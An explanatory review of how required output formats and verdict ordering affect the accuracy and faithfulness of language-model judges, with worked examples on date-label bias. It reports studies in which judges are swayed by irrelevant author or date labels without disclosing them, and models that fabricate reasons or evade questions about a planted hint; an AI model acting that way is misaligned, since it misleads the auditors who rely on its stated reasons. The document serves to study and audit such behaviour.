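# Structured output formats and the faithfulness of reasoning in language model judges

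## Model judges, fixed answer formats and faithful reasoning

A model judge is a language model that scores an answer, or picks the better of two, in place of a human grader. The answers usually come from other language models. Most developers want the judge to reply in a fixed format that software can read, often a small record with one field for the verdict and one for a short reason. People can later read that reason to learn why the judge decided as it did. How much they learn depends on its faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasoning reflects what determined the verdict.

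In several well-known experiments, model judges changed their verdicts in response to information that should have been irrelevant, such as the supposed author of an answer, but didn't mention it in their reasons. Some of those experiments also required judges to give the verdict first and then only a brief reason. A brief reason has little room for anything beyond the main point, and a reason written after the verdict cannot change it. Readers therefore need to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the model when interpreting these results.

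### What a judge does, and for whom

Judges mostly either give a single answer a numerical score or choose the one they prefer of two answers, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) write the scoring task as $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$, where $I$ is the instruction to the judge, $Q$ the question, $R$ the answer under review and $y$ the score. For a comparison, the judge receives two answers, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$, and $y$ names the preferred one. Developers often add a rubric of criteria or a reference answer to grade against. Ye and colleagues warn that contextual factors easily sway the score of a single answer when the judge has no reference answer, and they regard comparison as safer. However, when comparing answers, some judges favour whichever one is in a particular position.

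Model judges are most familiar from benchmarks. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to decide whether mathematical answers matched the correct ones and GPT-5.2 to rate the quality of prose. Judges are also used in training. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons are central to collecting the preferences that developers train models on, while single scores matter more for reward modelling (producing the score a model is trained to increase) and for feedback to students. In safety tests, a judge may read a model's replies to dangerous requests and mark those that comply. A biased judge probably does the most damage in training, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards.

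*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats a judge as a measuring instrument made up of a model version, a prompt, a rubric, a scale, decoding settings and a threshold. Validation applies to the whole combination. The answer format is set by the prompt and the decoding settings, so on this view a test can show that GPT-4o, for example, is a silent judge with a particular prompt and answer format, but not that it is one in general.

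Model judges are asked to answer in a fixed format because a script has to extract their verdicts, and a benchmark run can need thousands of them. A sentence such as "I slightly prefer the second, though the first is more accurate" is awkward for a script to parse, even though a person can read it easily. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* lists the problems that arise when a program expects a structured record but the model's output isn't constrained to that structure: invalid syntax, missing fields, inconsistent data types, and the need for extra code to catch errors and retry.

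### Four ways to impose a form

A structured output is an answer that must follow a fixed form. The usual form is JSON, a plain-text notation for records with named fields. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the values each may take. Developers can enforce the form more or less strictly.

The loosest way to get a fixed answer format is to ask for it in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that requests a line of step-by-step reasoning and then a line with a score from 1 to 10. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instead requests a single integer "with no explanation". Such a request doesn't guarantee the format. Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released in 2024 and 2025, such as Qwen3-32B. When JSON was requested only in the prompt,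 65% of the models' replies were valid.

JSON mode, a setting OpenAI introduced in 2023, makes a model's reply valid JSON. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's August 2024 announcement of JSON mode's successor, states that JSON mode does not guarantee that the reply will follow a particular schema. A judge in JSON mode could therefore return valid JSON that names the verdict field "winner" when the script looks for "selected_response", or that omits the reason for the verdict.

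Enforcing the schema itself takes constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time drawing from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required form. The permitted tokens keep their relative odds, as Lee and colleagues set out. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the text so far, and let $v(t)$ be 1 if the form permits $t$ and 0 if it does not. The model then draws its next token from

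$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)\,v(t)}{\sum_{s} p(s)\,v(s)}.$$

The sum runs over all tokens $s$, so the probabilities of the permitted ones again add up to 100%. Suppose a judge has reached the verdict field, where the schema allows only 1 or 2. The model gives "1" a probability of 50%, "2" a probability of 20%, and spreads the remaining 30% over tokens that begin other answers, such as "Both" or "Neither". The constraint removes that 30% and rescales the rest, giving "1" about 71% and "2" about 29%. The recorded verdict doesn't show that 30% of the probability had been on other answers.

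According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model fills in fields in the order of the schema, so the developer's field order determines whether a judge gives its verdict or its reason first. Anthropic's platform puts required fields before optional ones whatever the order of the schema, so an optional reason comes after a required verdict. Anthropic also automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt. Because the model is then both asked for the format and constrained to it, experiments on that platform cannot easily separate the two effects.

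The remaining method is the forced function call. Function calling lets a model fill in the arguments of a function that the developer's program then runs. The function need not do anything, and Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* recommends tool definitions as a way to get JSON in a given schema. Under the setting that OpenAI's *Function calling* labels "Forced Function", the model must call one named function, such as one that records a verdict. This is the strictest method because, as a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains, a forced call starts the model's reply for it, so no visible reasoning comes before the call, "even if explicitly asked". Anthropic's current documentation rules out forced calls altogether on several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

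This ordering is only approximate. Without OpenAI's strict mode, the arguments of a function call follow the schema on a best-effort basis, which is looser than constrained decoding. OpenAI also explained, in a passage that the developer Simon Willison reproduced in August 2024, that when the model could choose whether to call a function, it could send a text reply along with the call, while schema-enforced output contained only the JSON. A study that reports only "JSON output" therefore leaves out how strictly the schema was enforced and whether the model could also write text outside the JSON.

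Any of these methods may make a model less accurate than it is when answering in free prose. Lee and colleagues found this loss in open-weight models, but hardly any in most of the newer closed ones. Some developers avoid the problem through two-pass generation, in which the model answers in free prose and a second step converts the answer to the required format.

### Two kinds of reasoning, two kinds of failure

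The word "reasoning" can refer to two texts. A rationale is the reason a judge gives in its visible answer, whether in one field of a record or in several paragraphs of prose. A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its visible answer. A required format can constrain the rationale without constraining the trace. When Lee and colleagues combined traces with constrained decoding, the constraint applied only to the visible answer.

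The trace seems to be the better evidence for an auditor, but auditors rarely get it from closed models. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Users receive at most a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models they receive it only if they request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with hidden reasoning and an optional summary. If a trace mentioned an irrelevant label and the summary omitted it, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the judge never mentioned it. An auditor who runs an open-weight model can read the whole trace.

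On Anthropic's platform, a developer also cannot simply move the trace into the record, because a field that requests the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead. Developers who follow this advice will build judges with a brief reason field, and the effect of that field on disclosure is disputed.

Bias and non-disclosure are separate failures as well. A contextual cue is information in the prompt that should not affect the verdict, such as a label naming an answer's author. Contextual bias is a change in verdicts that a cue causes while the graded text stays the same. Ye and colleagues test for bias in general by altering one irrelevant feature and comparing the verdicts before and after. Some of their alterations rewrite an answer, for example by making it longer. Others leave both answers alone and add a remark to the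 instruction, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the first. Only these added remarks are contextual cues as defined here. The verdict shift is the measured change in verdicts when someone adds, removes or swaps a cue. Disclosure is a statement, in the rationale or the trace, that the cue influenced the verdict.

A biased judge's rationale can openly report the bias. If the judge prefers the answer with the recent date and its rationale cites the date as a reason, a user can discount the verdict. The bias is more worrying when the date changes the verdict but the rationale mentions only clarity. A rationale can also cite the date when the verdict would have been the same without it, which seems transparent but is false. A judge unaffected by dates will normally, and correctly, not mention them, so counting rationales that omit the date reveals little until someone has also measured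 how much the date shifts the verdict.

### One pair of answers, graded twice

Suppose a model judge is comparing two answers to the question of why salt melts ice on roads. Response 1 explains that salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point. Response 2 explains the same thing and adds that salt stops working in severe cold. The prompt also labels Response 1 as written recently, in 2025, and Response 2 as written a long time ago, in 1950. The chemistry has not changed since 1950, so the dates should not affect the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used labels like these and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the response labelled as newer and never mentioned the label.

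The first grading uses the form from that study, a JSON object with the number of the better response and then a brief reason. The second uses the same question, answers and labels but lets the judge reply in free prose. Both replies below are invented, to show the kind of thing each form might produce. In JSON:

```
{"selected_response": 1,
 "reason": "Response 1 explains more clearly how salt lowers the freezing point of water."}
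```

In free prose:

> Both responses give the right mechanism. Response 2 also correctly mentions that salt fails in severe cold, which is useful. But Response 2 dates from 1950, and I would trust the recent answer more on a scientific question. I choose Response 1.

The JSON reply gives an auditor the verdict and one claim about clarity, which is vague enough to be hard to refute. It doesn't mention the dates. They may have played no part in the verdict. Or the model may have based the verdict on them and left them out, either because the format called for only a verdict and one brief reason or because this model would not have mentioned them in any format.

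The prose reply is more useful because it records a point in favour of the losing answer and gives the date as the reason for passing over it. But the stated reason may not be the real one. To check it, the auditor has to swap the labels, leave the two responses unchanged, and ask again. If the judge now chooses Response 2, the date probably did affect the verdict. The same swap works on the JSON judge, where it would expose a bias that the reason field does not show. Verdicts can vary from run to run or depend on incidental wording, so a proper audit repeats the swap over many pairs.

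Even a large audit of this kind would leave the cause of the missing date uncertain, because the two replies differ in more than punctuation. The JSON reply is shorter and gives the verdict first, whereas the prose reply happens to give the reasons first. With constrained decoding, the model would also have generated the two replies differently. The judge may also reach different verdicts in the two formats, in which case the prose reply is a faithful account of a different decision from the one in the JSON reply.

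A fixed answer format may cause a judge to leave context out of its rationale, or the judge may leave it out whatever the format. If the format is the cause, the same model with the same pairs and labels should mention the context more often in free prose, while its verdicts shift about as much as before. If the format is not the cause, the free prose will be longer but still omit the dates. Free prose might also reduce the shift itself, leaving less to disclose. In the first case, a developer can get more honest rationales by changing the schema. In the second, no schema will help, and the auditor has to keep swapping labels.

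## How a required format affects reasoning accuracy

Most measurements of how a required format changes a model's reasoning come from problems with known answers, such as school mathematics and logic puzzles. Researchers put the same questions to a model in free prose and in the required format, then compare the scores. The format cost is the difference:

$$\text{format cost} = \text{accuracy in free prose} - \text{accuracy in the required format}.$$

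A model's measured accuracy may drop when a format is required. The prompt could cause the drop, because a request for JSON may change how the model approaches a problem. The decoder could also cause it, because constrained decoding blocks tokens that the model would otherwise have written. Or the drop could be an artefact of the comparison, if the prompts with and without the required format differ in other ways or if the scoring program parses one kind of answer more reliably. Researchers have attributed the drop to each of these causes since 2024, and they still disagree.

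### How masking can change an answer

Constrained decoding, also called masking, rescales the permitted tokens at every step. If $Z_i$ is their total probability at step $i$, a permitted token with probability $p_i$ ends up with $p_i / Z_i$. Over a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens these factors multiply:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ without the constraint, and $q(y)$ is the probability with it. The product in the denominator differs between answers, so masking can change which answer is most likely.

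Suppose a judge compares an answer with a reference, and the form permits only two verdicts, each three tokens long: "better than reference" and "worse than reference". The answer is tidy but mistaken, and in free prose the model would usually write "better organised but wrong". It gives "better" a probability of 60% as the first token and "worse" 40%. After "better", it gives "than" only 2%, because it nearly always continues with "organised". After "worse", it gives "than" 90%. The third token, "reference", then follows with certainty. (The numbers are invented.)

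| Verdict | Probability in free prose | Share of the permitted verdicts | Probability under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| better than reference | 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% | 3% | 60% |
| worse than reference | 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% | 97% | 40% |

Masking makes "better than reference" the more likely verdict, even though the model would almost never write that phrase in free prose. The mask checks only the next token. It allows "better" because a permitted verdict starts with that word, and after that it allows only "than".

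*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example. A model picks each digit, 0 or 1, at random, and the format permits any five-digit string that either starts with 1 or is all zeros. Seventeen strings qualify, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all attempts begin with 0 and can then continue only with zeros. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to avoid this, a decoder would have to weight each possible next token by the model's chance of completing a permitted answer from there. Lee and colleagues note that exact sampling of this kind is intractable, although several methods approximate it.

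Some forced tokens do no harm. If all permitted records open with the same brace, forcing that brace leaves their relative odds unchanged. The distortion at a single step equals $-\log Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the total probability the model gave the permitted tokens before the constraint was applied. The distortion is therefore large when that probability is small, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that it accumulates over many such steps.

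A proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It shows that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, provided that the form permits that answer and that the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Each $Z_i$ is at most 1, so dividing $p(y)$ by them cannot lower it. In the example above, the correct verdict is "worse than reference", and masking raises its probability from 36% to 40%.

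However, the proof counts any answer outside the required form as wrong. A person reading the judge's free prose would accept "better organised but wrong" as a negative verdict, and would find nearly 99% of the replies right. Masking in this example therefore gains 4 points under the proof's scoring but loses 59 under the person's. The proof also treats the reasoning as fixed. When the constraint applies to the reasoning too, as when a judge writes its reasons inside a JSON field, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it could raise or lower accuracy.

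### An early finding and two replies

Tam, Wu and colleagues started the dispute over whether required formats reduce reasoning accuracy with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Scores on the reasoning tasks were generally lower under stricter formats. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in plain text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and 49% when the prompt specified them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored between 89% and 90% in all three conditions.

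Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning under a format. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on the same problems, but about 60% of its JSON replies contained parsing errors. On a task called Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasons, so it answered without reasoning first. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the set of answers reduces errors. When they tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, its average scores on the three reasoning tasks stayed within three points of plain text.

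In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the finding on behalf of .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding tool Outlines. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but Kurt's objections are specific and he published the code for his reruns. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool, whereas the plain-text prompt specified the output format.

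Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of a second language model to extract answers from the replies. Kurt scored the same stored plain-text replies from Llama-3-8B in three ways, and measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a more forgiving set of patterns. Scoring alone can therefore produce a difference as large as most reported drops in accuracy from required formats.

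When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, accuracy was slightly higher with enforced structure than without it: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These results come from one small model. Both Last Letter figures come from a prompt that asked for JSON, so that comparison shows only that enforcing the format did no harm once the prompt had requested it. His schema also allowed only four capital letters in the answer field, which by itself rules out some wrong answers.

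Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to make the prompts comparable by asking GPT-4o for a reasoning part and an answer part in every condition, whether in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML (the last two are also text notations for structured data). They also varied the role that the prompt gave the model, such as teacher, chef or detective, and pooled the results. In 43 of 48 scenarios, they found no causal effect of the format on whether the answer was correct.

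The 48 scenarios are 24 pairings of a task with a format, each counted at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. The five exceptions come from three pairings, and in one, YAML raised accuracy from 94% to 98%. The lack of a significant effect in the other pairings is also limited evidence that format has no effect. GPT-4o scored at least 94% in plain text on three of the eight tasks, so these were easy for it. Another task had only 40 questions, and an eight-point advantage for JSON on that task was not significant.

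In the same study, GPT-4.1's accuracy on tracking shuffled objects fell from 98.5% to 85.9% when the prompt asked for JSON. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84% to 60% on GSM8K, even though Yuan and colleagues counted only questions on which it had produced valid JSON. The reasoning model o3 showed no significant change on the three tasks they gave it. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4o can follow a simple two-field format on most of these tasks without losing accuracy, but it isn't safe to assume the same of smaller models.

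### The request or the decoder

Lee and colleagues tried to separate the accuracy lost by asking for a format from the accuracy lost by enforcing it. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, they tested three reasoning tasks in each of the four formats, with and without constrained decoding, for a total of 144 combinations. Accuracy differed significantly from free prose in 76 of these and was lower in 72. Competition mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses and logic puzzles for 26. On graduate-level science questions, most of the differences were too small to be significant.

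To find the source of the losses, the researchers held the prompt constant and switched constrained decoding on and off. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the format was only requested. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but did not make the models more accurate.

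Asking for a structured format seems to affect accuracy partly by changing how much a model writes. The structured reply was shorter than the free-prose reply in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free prose most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, and reply length may vary most on hard questions, but the pattern held for all six models, with and without constrained decoding.

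The scoring method also affected the results. Lee and colleagues first extracted the mathematical answers with a program, which missed correct ones wrapped in markup. When they replaced it with a model judge, the average loss on mathematics shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6. Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, address a related problem by reporting two figures, one for replies that follow the format and one for all replies regardless of format. Both figures matter to a developer who needs a verdict that a script can read.

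The newer closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. With an enforced XML grammar, however, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. With enforced JSON, it did slightly better on the same problems than in free prose. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

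A second result on closed models is consistent with this. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests how accurately models extract facts into a record. In one comparison, the prompt always includes the schema, and only its enforcement varies. Enforcement changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. However, extraction needs less step-by-step working than competition mathematics, so enforcement may have had less reasoning to disrupt.

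Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports the opposite division of blame. He tested three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each and the reasoning trace switched off:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free prose | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy with JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
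| Cost of the request, in points | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of enforcement, in points | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Two of the models in Verma's study became more accurate when asked for JSON, and the large loss came from enforcing the format on Llama-3.1-8B. Verma's results differ most from those of Lee and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which both studies include. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics test, that model lost about 9 points when the prompt asked for JSON. They used competition problems and Verma used school problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap, but neither study included the other's problems.

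The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more puzzling. Yuan and colleagues found that its GSM8K accuracy fell by about 24 points when the format was requested but not enforced. That is close to the total loss that Verma found and attributed almost entirely to the decoder. Differences in prompt wording may explain the discrepancy. Verma's prompt may also have helped the models more than Yuan's did, in which case the format request alone would have reduced their accuracy very little.

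*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) suggests one reason why enforcing a format might hurt some models more than others. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often benefited from constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models frequently got worse at generation tasks. Measurements of token probabilities show that the constraint moved models from their most probable wording to less probable structured alternatives. Masking distorts output most when the permitted tokens had little probability beforehand, as they did here.

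Nguyen and colleagues found that, across eleven open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both had the same prompt and expected format. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by fixing the type or length of the answer field. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between formats to differences in the prompts' instructions.

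On balance, requesting a format appears to be a more common cause of accuracy losses in open-weight models than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues covered more models, tasks and formats than Verma did, and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support their findings. But the 1.6-point average does not reliably predict how enforcement will affect any one model. Enforcement usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the loss is severe in a few cases (Llama-3.1-8B in Verma's test, GPT-5.4-nano under XML). A developer can easily check the effect by running the same prompt with and without enforcement.

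### Long schemas, hard problems and Claude Haiku 4.5

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) soon challenged the finding that newer closed models lose little or no accuracy when a format is required. Fan argues that a required format is harmless when a model has capacity to spare, but substantially reduces accuracy when the task takes all of the model's capacity. Fan's main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection.

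The JSON prompt in that test was 1,774 characters long. It asked for a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, likely pitfalls, a series of steps with a check on each, and a final verification. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from this extra work rather than from JSON. To tell the two apart, Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose under plain headings.

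Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short request to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The extra content in the detailed prompt accounts for about 8 of the 36 points lost, and the JSON format accounts for the other 28. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% under the same three conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all of them. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

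Sonnet's result is less reliable than it appears. Sonnet scored 93% with the long JSON prompt in an earlier batch, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated it. Its scores with other prompts held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but outside researchers can't check it, and a drop only with the long schema is also consistent with the format reducing accuracy.

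Fan also compared the ways developers impose a format in practice, using GPT-4o-mini on the same hard problems. The model scored 60% in free prose, 51% in JSON mode with no particular schema, 34% with the long JSON prompt, and 10% under a forced function call. Under the forced call, it wrote only the call's arguments, with no working before them, and its median output was 328 tokens, compared with 752 in free prose. When the function call was optional, the model nearly always skipped it, and it scored 57%.

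The 10% figure should not be generalized to all function calling. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on five of eight tasks when given a function with separate arguments for its reasoning and its answer than when given a written format request. Their tasks were mostly easier and their model was stronger, but a function that leaves room for reasoning also differs from one that a model has to fill in without any. Fan found something similar with plain JSON. GPT-4o scored 59% with a short schema that had a reasoning field and 17% with a schema that had only an answer field, compared with 56% in free prose.

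Two studies, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Fan, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics and asked for JSON in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Fan attributes the difference to Lee and colleagues choosing problems within the model's ability. Difficulty probably explains less of the difference than Fan suggests, because Haiku's scores in free prose were close in the two studies, at 91.8% and 88.7%. The schemas and the limits on reply length differed much more.

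| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | JSON schema | Free prose | JSON | Format cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, mixed difficulty | short | 91.8% | 92.9% | −1.1 |
| Fan, hardest level | short, two fields | 86.0% | 90.3% | −4.3 |
| Fan, hardest level, limit of 2,048 tokens | long | 88.7% | 52.5% | 36.2 |
| Fan, hardest level, limit of 4,096 tokens | long | 88.7% | 81.7% | 7.0 |
| Fan, hardest level, limit of 8,192 tokens | long | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4.7 |

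With a short schema, Haiku lost no accuracy in either study. With the long schema, 49% of its replies were cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens, as Lee and colleagues had done, removed most of the loss. Haiku was especially vulnerable because it writes long solutions. On problems that both models got right, it used a median of 665 tokens in free prose, against 94 for Sonnet. Harder problems also need longer solutions, which makes them more likely to reach the limit. The same long schema did not reduce Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K, presumably because there was room for both the solution and the form.

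A token limit can also bias a comparison in favour of the required format. Verma at first measured 27% accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B in free prose, although the model normally scores about 92%. He had left its reasoning trace switched on, and most replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Studies of how formats affect accuracy should therefore report how many replies hit the limit in each condition.

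Truncation doesn't explain everything in Fan's results. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit only raised its score with the long schema from 34% to 36%. This is the best evidence for the claim that reasoning and form-filling compete, at least in a weaker model. The evidence is weak for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the difference is only seven problems and is not statistically significant.

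In both studies, letting the model reason before it had to produce formatted output recovered most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the models could still solve the problems, but the required format interfered with their reasoning.

### What mathematics can tell us about judges

A judge that reads two answers and names the better one is often performing a task closer to classification than to competition mathematics. Tam and colleagues found that strict formats could help with classification, and Schall and de Melo found that instruction-tuned models stayed stable on it under constraints. The short record that most judges return also resembles the schemas that did not reduce Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy. A required format may well not change a judge's accuracy in simple comparisons. Judges that have to check a proof or trace a program are more likely to lose accuracy, since they must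 work through the problem before they can grade the answer.

However, accuracy is a poor proxy for whether a judge discloses what influenced its verdict. A model solving a hard problem needs its working to reach the answer, so a format that cuts the working short usually lowers the score. But a date label can sway a judge that never mentions it. The judge could omit the label from every rationale and still be equally accurate in JSON and prose. Yuan and colleagues, who scored answers and left the reasoning for later work, note that models sometimes reach correct answers by flawed reasoning.

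Two of the results on mathematics suggest warnings for work on judges. First, required formats tend to shorten replies, and a remark about who wrote an answer, or when, seems easy to drop from a short reply. This is only a guess about judges, because none of these studies looked for such remarks. Second, a required format may change the verdicts themselves. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, about a quarter of the answers that were right in free prose were wrong in the required format. Some of those answers would also have changed between two runs in free prose, because the tests used random sampling and took only one sample per question. Anyone who compares a judge's rationales across formats should first check how often the verdicts agree across formats, and how often they agree between runs in the same format.

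Fan's prose control is worth using with judges. In the example of the salt and the icy road, the judge would give the number of the better response and one brief reason in plain text, without JSON. If it mentions the dates in the plain-text reason but not in the JSON record, the notation or its enforcement caused the omission. If it omits them from both, the next step is to vary the length of the reason, because a judge limited to one sentence may omit the dates in any notation.

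## Verdict before reasons, or reasons before verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so each new token can depend only on the prompt and the text already written. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, express this as a product of conditional probabilities. For a reply with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

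Suppose the reply consists of a verdict $y$ and a rationale $r$. In a verdict-first format, the product splits into

$$P(y, r \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y),$$

and in a reasons-first format into

$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r).$$

Any joint distribution can be factored in either order, so the equations alone do not show what caused what. They matter here because each one matches the order in which the model generates the text. A verdict-first judge generates its verdict before any of the rationale exists, while a reasons-first judge can use the rationale to reach its verdict. The prompt $x$ also differs slightly between the two formats because it has to specify the order.

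Verdict-first prompts are easy to find. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) includes one for grading summaries, with the order "score first, then a rationale". *The Silent Judge* used the same order in its experiments with date labels.

### Reasons written after the fact

When a judge gives its verdict first, the rationale that follows cannot have produced it. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, point out that stopping the model right after the score would give the same output as asking for a score alone.

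A reasoning trace complicates this. With a trace $h$, the verdict-first factorisation becomes

$$P(h, y, r \mid x) = P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)\,P(r \mid x, h, y).$$

The trace can now affect both the verdict and the rationale, so the rationale may repeat reasoning that led to the verdict, but it may also leave that reasoning out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a hint in a model's trace and then asked the model why its answer lacked an item that normally appeared there. It sorted the explanations by whether they disclosed the hint, fabricated another reason or evaded the question.

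A rationale written after the verdict can be true even without a trace. Suppose the judge of the two answers about salt and ice picks Response 1 because of its recent date. When it writes the reason, the date labels are still in the prompt and it can still draw on the internal states it computed while choosing the verdict, so it can cite the date. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the general point that reasoning after the fact can be faithful and reasoning before the answer can be unfaithful, although reasoning after the fact has more ways to go wrong.

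Some evidence suggests that explanations written after the answer are informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected yes-or-no answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, along with either step-by-step reasoning or a justification requested after the answer. Two other models then predicted how the answering model would respond to a related question, with and without seeing its explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points, and after-the-fact justifications raised it by 31.5. For the stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

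The differences between the two kinds of explanation are too small to favour either. The test was also about factual knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. A justification might help a reader predict answers to related questions but fail to mention an irrelevant label that had changed the original answer.

### Leaning towards an answer before reasoning

Putting the reasons first allows them to affect the verdict, but does not ensure that they do. They have an effect only if $P(y \mid x, r)$ changes with $r$. Suppose a judge writes a rationale favouring Response 1 in 70% of runs and one favouring Response 2 in the other 30%. If it always follows its rationale, it will choose Response 1 in 70% of runs. If it chooses Response 1 in 95% of runs whichever rationale it has written, the rationale makes no difference. (These numbers are invented.)

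A date label can also change a reasons-first judge's verdict, either directly or by changing the reasons the model writes first. In the second case, the model might praise the newer answer's clarity only because that answer is labelled as newer. The rationale would then influence the verdict but still hide the label's role as the original cause.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a test for the first problem. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and check what answer the model gives. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences are probably after-the-fact reasoning, even though they appear before the answer. A developer could do the same with a reasons-first judge, but the test would not detect a label that had already influenced the first sentence.

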